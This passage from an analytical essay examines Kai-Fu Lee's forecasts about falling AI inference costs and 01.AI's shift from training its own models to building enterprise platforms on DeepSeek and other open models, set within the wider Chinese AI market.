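The low cost also weakens the case for owning a model. If 01.AI could match GPT-4o for a few million dollars, other competent teams could too, and the advantage Lee hoped to get from training his own model would not last long.

### Testing the tenfold forecast

Lee's forecast was too cautious when judged by the price of a fixed level of performance, though the answer depends on what is held constant. Epoch AI chose a test score and recorded the cheapest model that could reach it at each date. By February 2025, prices per token had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. The cheapest model that could match GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024.

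But the series excludes reasoning models such as o1, which write many extra tokens before they answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) included those tokens by calculating the cost of the whole test, multiplying the tokens each model used by their price. They compared models with equal scores from April 2024 to October 2025 and found that costs fell by a factor of five to ten a year on science and mathematics. On the science test, the yearly factor was about 31 for the highest scores but only 1.7 for the lowest. They had too few results on software engineering to establish that costs had fallen there.

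A LessWrong post, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, reports a more favorable cost trend for programming. On a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, the cost of matching GPT-4 fell from about $0.60 to $0.0014.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, and warns that the group's earlier price series was unusually vulnerable to models trained towards the tests. It gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where scoring about 27% took 43 million tokens with one OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with another that December. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold, which is a rate of about fivefold a year.

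Market prices have fallen more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices in the cheapest tier of models halve every 1.1 years. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the effective price firms pay for tokens fell 41% between March and September 2026, according to the payments company Ramp.

| Source | What is being priced | Fall in a year |
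|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to February 2025 | A token from the cheapest model with a given score | 9 to 900 times, median 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2024–2025 | A whole test at a given score | 5 to 10 times |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | A given capability | Roughly 5 to 10 times |
| Du, 2020–2026 | A token from the cheapest tier of models | About 1.9 times |
| Roytburg, March–September 2026 | An average token that firms buy | About 2.9 times, if the pace held |

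Lee's forecast was good for a fixed capability, though slightly high by the more careful measures. The lower rates do not contradict it, because cheap models are far better in 2026 than they were in 2023, and a firm that keeps moving to better models gives up part of the saving in exchange for quality.

Companies that always want the best model benefit least from falling prices. Du found almost no steady fall in the price of flagship models, because the reasoning models among them cost on average 31.5 times as much as others.

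### Cheaper tokens and dearer tasks

An application developer's cost for a finished task depends on both the price per token and k, the number of tokens per request. If the price per token falls to a tenth but an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) uses twenty times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

*The Price of AI Is Not the Cost of AI* (Bellio, 2026) describes how costs add up when a developer asks an assistant to fix a bug. The assistant searches the code, reads documentation, writes a patch and runs a test. If the test fails, it fetches more material and tries again. Bellio writes for IBM, which sells services to companies with this problem, but assistants do work this way. A small model can even cost more than a large one if it needs more corrections.

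Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect. Achieving a given benchmark score became much cheaper, but the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose because people tested larger models that reasoned for longer.

Lee had noticed the problem of delay, but not that of cost. *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee* (Sun, 2024) reports that he said in December 2024 that "slow thinking" might make a model twenty times slower. His solution was to start with a very fast model, so that an answer took six seconds instead of a minute. If the delay comes from writing twenty times as many tokens, the cost also rises twentyfold, cancelling more than a year of the savings he expected.

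A higher bill can be worth paying. An agent that costs $20 and saves a programmer a day of work is a better purchase than a chatbot answer that costs a cent and saves nothing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in October 2026 that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month. The researchers don't pay those prices, so this is weak evidence about ordinary customers. But it shows how quickly growth in token use can exceed a tenfold yearly fall in price, since twelve monthly doublings multiply use by about 4,000.

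### The boom of 2025

In the December 2024 dialogue that Sun reported, Lee predicted that the boom in AI-first applications would be the biggest event of 2025, for both consumers and businesses. Global Player's *AI in 2025*, a set of podcast notes, records a similar prediction of fewer demonstrations and more real use. Lee had already said in March 2023 that productivity applications were about to boom, and in May 2024 he called that year the first of the boom. Zhu, who doubted the model companies, had predicted a 2025 boom before Lee did.

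Lee's predicted order for the arrival of applications, which follows from TC-PMF, changed less than his predicted dates. He expected productivity tools first, because people already pay for help with writing or video editing. In May 2024 he said these tools had reached TC-PMF, and he expected 01.AI's overseas productivity apps to bring in more than 100 million yuan that year and roughly cover their costs. AI search became feasible once a query cost less than a cent. Free consumer apps needed the cheapest inference, because they gather a large audience before they earn anything. Lee expected these apps to be the great opportunity for Chinese teams, who had built such products in the mobile era. He also saw early signs of business applications in retail, games and government.

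The record since then best supports the first step. Programming, a productivity use, has become one of the main markets for AI. Use in research has also grown quickly. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged help from AI, up from 4% in April. This growth came later than Lee predicted, and much of it depends on models that did not exist in 2025, not just on cheaper versions of old ones.

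A fair comparison of generative AI with the mobile internet has to look at both at the same age. Three years after opening its App Store in July 2008, Apple reported more than 200 million users of its mobile devices and $2.5 billion paid to developers in total. Apple kept 30% of sales, so customers had spent about $3.6 billion on apps over those three years. In October 2025, when ChatGPT was almost three years old, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had 800 million weekly users. The next month he said OpenAI would end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion.

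AI was therefore well ahead of Apple's App Store at the same age, in both users and direct revenue. Some of the lead comes from timing. iPhone owners had to buy a new device, while ChatGPT reached people through phones and computers they already had, so its growth was partly due to the earlier platforms. App sales also leave out most of the business that mobile eventually generated, because advertising, ride-hailing and food delivery grew mainly outside the store's payment system, and several years later.

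Another difference is that Apple's $2.5 billion went to outside developers, who are the evidence that a platform exists, whereas OpenAI's revenue goes first to the owner of the model, and a large share of it comes from OpenAI's own application, ChatGPT. High revenue at the model companies proves strong demand for AI, but it is weak evidence that Lee's "platform" leaves room for many profitable businesses built on top of it.

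Revenue also doesn't show how much money a company has left after paying for computing. Mobile developers never faced computing bills like those of AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### When inference is no longer the obstacle

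Critics of the cheap-inference argument can point to Lee's own figures. In October 2024 he said that some Chinese competitors were spending more than thirty yuan to attract each user, up from just over ten, and that many of those users soon left. Thirty yuan would have bought about 30 million tokens from Yi-Lightning, enough for 3,000 searches of the size in his essay. By then, even cheaper inference would have done little for a consumer app, because its problem was other costs, such as attracting users. Lee sensibly decided not to launch new consumer apps in China.

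Lee was less careful about "digital humans", the artificial presenters that 01.AI sold to shops and restaurants. He told TMTPost that a human host might earn a merchant 1,000 yuan in an hour of live video, whereas a digital one could broadcast for a thousand hours. Even if the digital host earned half as much per hour, the merchant would make 500 times as much in total. This assumes that viewers and buyers increase in proportion to the hours broadcast, which cheap inference does not ensure.

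An early sign of this came in August 2024, when the research firm Gartner judged that generative AI had passed its "peak of inflated expectations" and that businesses were turning from models to uses that would repay the cost. By then, token prices had been falling fast for more than a year and were already much lower than at the height of the excitement. Use has grown enormously since.

Falling prices can also be a sign of trouble. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, noted that the drop in token prices during 2026 raised doubts about the supposedly unlimited demand for computing power. Application developers can still welcome lower prices, at least until competitors pass the savings on to customers.

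The best evidence on productivity comes from programming, where adoption has gone furthest. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Making a product also involves deciding what to build, checking that it works and persuading people to use it, and cheaper tokens do less to speed up those steps.

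## 01.AI's change of course and the Chinese market after DeepSeek

In October 2024, Lee used the launch of Yi-Lightning to deny reports that some of China's six leading model start-ups had given up pretraining. According to TMTPost, he said 01.AI "will never abandon pre-training", and that neither money nor chips would be an obstacle for any of the six if they had enough talent and determination. Less than three months later, most of 01.AI's training staff were moving to Alibaba.

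### How 01.AI left the model race

Lee gave his fullest account of the change in a January 2025 interview with the Chinese publication LatePost, which Wallstreetcn carried in English as *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025). 01.AI had planned a larger successor to Yi-Large, called Yi-X-Large, but dropped it in May or June 2024 because Yi-Large itself was neither fast nor cheap. By the third quarter Lee thought 01.AI needed to leave the largest models to bigger companies, and he then discussed this with Alibaba, an existing investor. His October promise was therefore true only in a narrow sense, because 01.AI had just pretrained Yi-Lightning and meant to train more models of that size but had already stopped trying to build the largest ones.

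The Chinese news site 36Kr, cited in TechNode's *01.AI refutes rumors of selling teams to Alibaba* (2025), reported that 01.AI laid off its entire pretraining and infrastructure teams in mid-December and that Alibaba had offered them jobs by the end of the month. Lee gave the same dates in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot* (2025), but he described a reassignment. He said that people who wanted to work on very large models would join a laboratory 01.AI was setting up with Alibaba Cloud and become Alibaba employees, while a small training team would stay at 01.AI.

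On 6 January Lee denied that 01.AI was selling its pretraining team, infrastructure or computing resources, the news service Yicai reported (Wu and Lu, 2025). 01.AI rented its GPUs, so it had none to sell. Lee would not tell LatePost whether Alibaba had paid anything. Whether or not 01.AI sold its pretraining team, losing it weakened the company's ability to train a leading model.

Lee still promised to pretrain models no larger than Yi-Lightning, and said a second version was under way. He said companies should stop pretraining once open-source models are as good as their own, but he thought no open-source model could yet replace Yi-Lightning. Later that month DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and on 17 March 01.AI launched a business platform built around DeepSeek's models. News Minimalist's *Chinese AI start-ups are reshaping business strategies* reported that 01.AI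 had stopped pretraining large models because of rising costs.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, dates Lee's concession to the period after DeepSeek's success. According to the record, however, Lee gave up the largest models before R1 appeared and stopped relying on his own smaller ones afterward.

### The cost of staying in

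Lee told LatePost that a cluster of 5,000 to 10,000 GPUs would cost $200 million to $300 million a year. That was 14 to 21 times 01.AI's 2024 revenue of a little over 100 million yuan (about $14 million). The $3 million he had quoted for pretraining Yi-Lightning covered one successful run, not a year of experiments. ByteDance reportedly planned to spend $7 billion on large models in 2025, more than all the leading Chinese model start-ups had raised.

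He was less consistent about whether larger models were still worth building. He told LatePost that the scaling law, the tendency of models to improve as developers add data and computing power, was slowing. He said that going from 100,000 GPUs to a million might give only the value of 300,000. Yet he told 36Kr the same week that doubts about scaling had not caused the decision. By July 2026, he gave a simpler reason in 企业家杂志's *放弃热门通用大模型，李开复 65 岁二次创业，道出 AI 行业真相* (2026): foreign rivals were using so much money and computing power that 01.AI had no chance of winning. That reason fits the figures best. If extra GPUs had added so little, the rivals' spending would have been less of a threat.

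The Alibaba arrangement had a technical rationale. A very large "teacher" model can label examples and write new ones to train a smaller "student" model. Alibaba would pay for the teacher, and 01.AI would train the cheaper student. Lee asked LatePost whether anyone needs to rebuild Android to create a great mobile app. In 2023, however, he had founded 01.AI on the premise that an AI company did need to build its own underlying model.

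### DeepSeek as the kernel

Lee now described the platform by comparing DeepSeek's models to the Windows kernel, which is of little use until somebody adds menus and applications. As an example, he said in the March 2025 Bloomberg interview, *彭博社对话李开复*, that a chief executive he knew had asked employees what they used DeepSeek for, and they said fortune telling.

01.AI's product, Wanzhi, supplies the missing layers. It installs a model securely for a company, fine-tunes it, and connects it to web search and the company's own documents. If an employee asks about parental leave, for instance, the software finds the relevant pages of the staff handbook and gives them to the model along with the question. Other tools let customers build agents.

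The analogy describes the product well, but it makes 01.AI's position look stronger than it is. Microsoft owned the Windows kernel, whereas 01.AI builds on a core that anyone can download, so it more closely resembles the firms that sell supported versions of Linux, the free operating system. Those firms can make money, but their competitors start with the same free core. 01.AI's competitors include Alibaba and ByteDance, which both run large cloud businesses.

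One advantage is that 01.AI can change its underlying model. Caixin Global's *Two Giants Compete for Position in AI* (2025) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3 could run on four Nvidia H20 chips, cutting deployment costs by 65% to 75% compared with DeepSeek R1. That was only about three months after 01.AI had chosen DeepSeek. 01.AI could get the saving by adopting Qwen3, while a company committed to its own model would have had to make that model equally cheap to deploy.

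The change gave up the more ambitious half of Lee's 2023 case for training a model.

| Argument in 2023 | Position after March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Open models can never match the best self-trained ones | Abandoned |
| A firm must train a model to understand and control it | Mostly abandoned, though fine-tuning gives some control |
| Foreign suppliers may cut off access | Kept, with Chinese open-weight models as the answer |
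| China needs models suited to its language and laws | Kept, but other companies train them |
| Many applications will share one platform | Kept, with 01.AI supplying the layer above the model |

### The "second path"

Lee presented the retreat as part of a wider Chinese strategy. He told Xu and colleagues that OpenAI's path was to spend ten times more every year and a half on a bigger model. He said China could not follow because it had between a third and a fiftieth of the resources and no access to the best chips. Its "second path" was to have researchers, engineers and chip designers work closely together to get more out of what they had.

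His favourite evidence is DeepSeek. 凤凰网's *李开复：中国AI将赢得全球覆盖战，靠开源和极致效率* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a later Bloomberg interview, reports his estimate that DeepSeek may have 1% to 3% of its American rivals' GPU capacity and still produce nearly comparable results. In March 2025 he had said that scarcity forced DeepSeek to make its GPUs ten times more effective. By these figures, DeepSeek has the equivalent of 10% to 30% of a rival's computing power, so efficiency alone doesn't explain the results. Some of the remaining gap may not matter, because American companies use many of their GPUs to serve customers.

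Lee gave much of the rest of the explanation in an early 2026 interview with the Financial Times, Olcott's *金融时报对话李开复* (2026). He said that putting a man on the moon is hardest for the first country, and that the second benefits from knowing it can be done. Chinese teams might also reverse-engineer American models or distil them, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. American companies studied DeepSeek too. Still, he credited the United States with the great majority of breakthroughs, so the follower's approach depends partly on someone else funding the original work.

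Lee has also changed his mind about why Chinese developers are frugal. In 2025 he explained it by saying that "necessity is the mother of innovation". *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he called it a misconception that export controls were the main reason, and said Chinese companies were naturally thriftier. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm TechBuzz China, has a third explanation for cheap Chinese AI, which *Mapping the China AI Ecosystem with Rui Ma* (Leong, 2026) summarises as brutal domestic competition. The cause matters to anyone building a business on these low prices, which can last if they come from good engineering but may not if nobody is making money.

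### How far behind, and how much cheaper?

Lee's estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models fell quickly and then stopped falling. He put it at seven years when ChatGPT appeared and about three months when DeepSeek released R1. In early 2026 he thought Google's Gemini might have stretched it to 12 months, with six as the midpoint of its swings. By November his estimate was six to 12 months. Olcott described the same range as the consensus, and the best open-weight models at the end of 2026 are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. China has therefore kept pace with American progress but has not closed the gap. Even if the lag in months stays steady, the gap in ability can widen, because models improve more in six months when progress speeds up.

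Lee told Bloomberg that Chinese open models offered the best quality of six months earlier at a third of the cost. The cost of a fixed capability has been falling roughly five- to tenfold a year, or 2.2- to 3.2-fold in six months, so a buyer who accepted a six-month-old standard would get most or all of that discount whoever made the model. This comparison gives Chinese developers slightly too little credit, since their competition helps push down prices everywhere.

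Lee illustrates the same trade-off with smartphones. He likens OpenAI and Anthropic to Apple, which sells the best product at a high price. Chinese companies are like Google with Android, offering something almost as good for less and winning more of the market, especially in countries where many people cannot afford an iPhone.

The comparison with Android is weakest on how Android made money. Google could give Android away because phones brought people to its search engine, advertising and app store. Alibaba can use a free model in a similar way, but DeepSeek and Moonshot (the developer of the Kimi models) have no comparable business behind them. *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* predicts that giants such as Alibaba and Tencent will benefit by putting AI into shopping and social media, while start-ups will struggle. It adds that European companies may try a free Chinese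 model but are much harder to persuade to use Chinese-owned data centres. A downloaded model then adds to China's market share but earns its developer nothing. Lee more or less accepted this at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he predicted that America would make more money from models while China had the larger market share.

His claim that China builds better applications has less support. In early 2025 he looked forward to Chinese AI apps ranking among the world's best that year. A year later he told Olcott that China would trail in business software, because its companies dislike paying for subscriptions, but would lead in consumer apps. He expected the big internet companies to drive this, and mentioned Tencent's WeChat, Alibaba's Taobao and ByteDance's Douyin. All three existed long before ChatGPT and would still work without a large model, so none is AI-first by Lee's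 own test. A Chinese lead would also have to be measured against ChatGPT's enormous audience.

In January 2025, LatePost asked Lee what it would mean if existing giants took most of the gains. He replied that AI-first applications would then be less disruptive than people imagined, which was why he did not expect that outcome. By 2026 he was saying that 01.AI avoided consumer products because the giants were too strong there. By his own reasoning, the giants' strength counts against the 2023 thesis, at least for consumer apps in China.

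### Three model makers or more?

When Bloomberg asked in March 2025 how many AI models the Chinese market could support, Lee guessed three, possibly four, and named DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. He included ByteDance because it could spread the cost of a model over more users than anyone else. He argued that most markets end with a winner that earns a lot, a runner-up that breaks even and "everyone else who dies". (In 01.AI's gentler Chinese version, the others mostly cannot be called successes.) He thought the market for foundation models was even harsher because they are hard to make money from directly.

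Some evidence soon supported Lee's view. The Korea Times (2025) reported that Baichuan, another of the six start-ups, had laid off its financial services team to concentrate on medicine. Caixin Global found that ByteDance's cloud arm was rapidly gaining share in the market for selling developers access to models.

The other start-ups did not follow 01.AI's change of course. Moonshot cut its marketing and put more effort into training. At the Shanghai conference, Lee called Moonshot's Kimi K3 model "excellent" and said 01.AI would use it. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their shares soared, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Inside China’s buzzing AI scene year after DeepSeek shock* (2026). Ten months earlier, Lee had said that nobody wanted to fund foundation models any more.

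01.AI's own choice of suppliers also counts against the forecast. TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM among the models 01.AI adapts for customers, and GLM comes from Zhipu. The forecast was wrong about who would be making good models in 2026. It could still prove right about who makes a profit, because Lee set no date and a rising share price doesn't show that a company covers its costs.

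### Selling to chief executives and governments

Lee told Huxiu's *对话李开复* (2026) that he wanted the heads of companies to let 01.AI redesign their businesses around AI, and no longer wanted to sell a single customer service agent for a few hundred thousand yuan. He said he had met more than a hundred chief executives in a year, about half of them outside China.

Lee is modelling 01.AI on Palantir, the American company that helps governments and large firms combine their scattered data and use it to make decisions. He compares an AI model to a brilliant new graduate who knows nothing about the employer. Palantir addresses this problem with an "ontology", a structured map of the organisation that records details such as who reports to whom, which data matter and who makes which decisions. Building one takes a lot of work inside the customer's business, and the customer cannot easily move it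 to another supplier, so it should tie customers to 01.AI more firmly than access to a model would.

01.AI's projects include a joint venture with the Thai conglomerate Charoen Pokphand that uses AI on chicken farms, and work on AI in Kazakhstan's schools. Lee also sits on Kazakhstan's AI council. He calls the government work "sovereign AI", for countries that fear depending on somebody else's models and data. Lee has dropped two of his 2024 rules. He had told TMTPost that 01.AI would not sell to businesses abroad, because their suppliers are usually local, and that it preferred charging for usage to building customised projects. By October 2026 roughly half its revenue came from outside China, and Lee was arguing that AI had made customisation fast enough to be profitable.

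Huxiu put 01.AI's orders at about 500 million yuan for 2025 and 1.5 billion (about $210 million) for 2026. The article's introduction describes the 2026 figure as the total of contracts so far, but the interviewer later calls it this year's target, and Lee does not correct the number or the word "target". He also said that 10% to 15% of his approaches to chief executives ended in a sale, and that a company-wide project costs tens of millions of yuan. At that rate, a hundred meetings would produce ten to fifteen contracts, which would reach 1.5 billion only if nearly all were worth close to 100 million yuan. Larger public contracts could make up the difference. 01.AI has announced one worth more than 150 million yuan with a high-tech zone in Neijiang, Sichuan.

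Even a signed order may bring in less than its face value, so investors have reason to wait for revenue figures. Lee told Olcott that 01.AI charges enough for the strategy work to cover its costs, and gets nothing more if the customer's results do not improve. These terms give customers good reason to trust the company.

Lee thinks generative AI can finally make business software a good market in China, provided four things happen:

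1. Chief executives wake up to the importance of AI.
2. Chinese companies pay for results instead of choosing the lowest bid.
3. AI creates larger gains that customers can measure.
4. The cost of putting AI to work, including the time spent on trials, falls sharply.

Huxiu's interviewer noted that not all of these signs had appeared. Lee agreed that China was the harder market, and told Olcott that perhaps one company in a hundred was ready for the sort of change he sells. The second condition looks like the main obstacle, since cheaper models don't change how companies buy.

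In October 2026, state-backed investors in Hangzhou and its Linping district agreed to put hundreds of millions of yuan into 01.AI, which will move its headquarters there. Two weeks later, Lee argued in Fortune that Chinese AI companies are "venture funded just like the American companies". Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out that investors with government ties took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025. 01.AI plans to list in Hong Kong in 2027.

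### A sound retreat or a failed platform?

Lee probably made the right decision. 01.AI could not afford to keep training large models, and DeepSeek was giving away models that 01.AI's customers preferred. He moved most of the cost to Alibaba before the money ran out, and orders appear to have grown several times over since. The change was still painful. He told 企业家杂志 that a third of the office's desks were empty at one point, and he ranked the year among the three darkest periods of his life.

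The change also counts against what Lee predicted in 2023. 01.AI was supposed to own a model on which other developers would build. In September 2026 it closed its public model service to them, and it now makes its money by adapting other companies' models. Zhipu and MiniMax kept training and went public at least a year before 01.AI will. The profits Lee had hoped for did not simply go to them or to DeepSeek, because 01.AI can use their open weights for free. Much of the value of a free model goes to the businesses that use it, which now include 01.AI.
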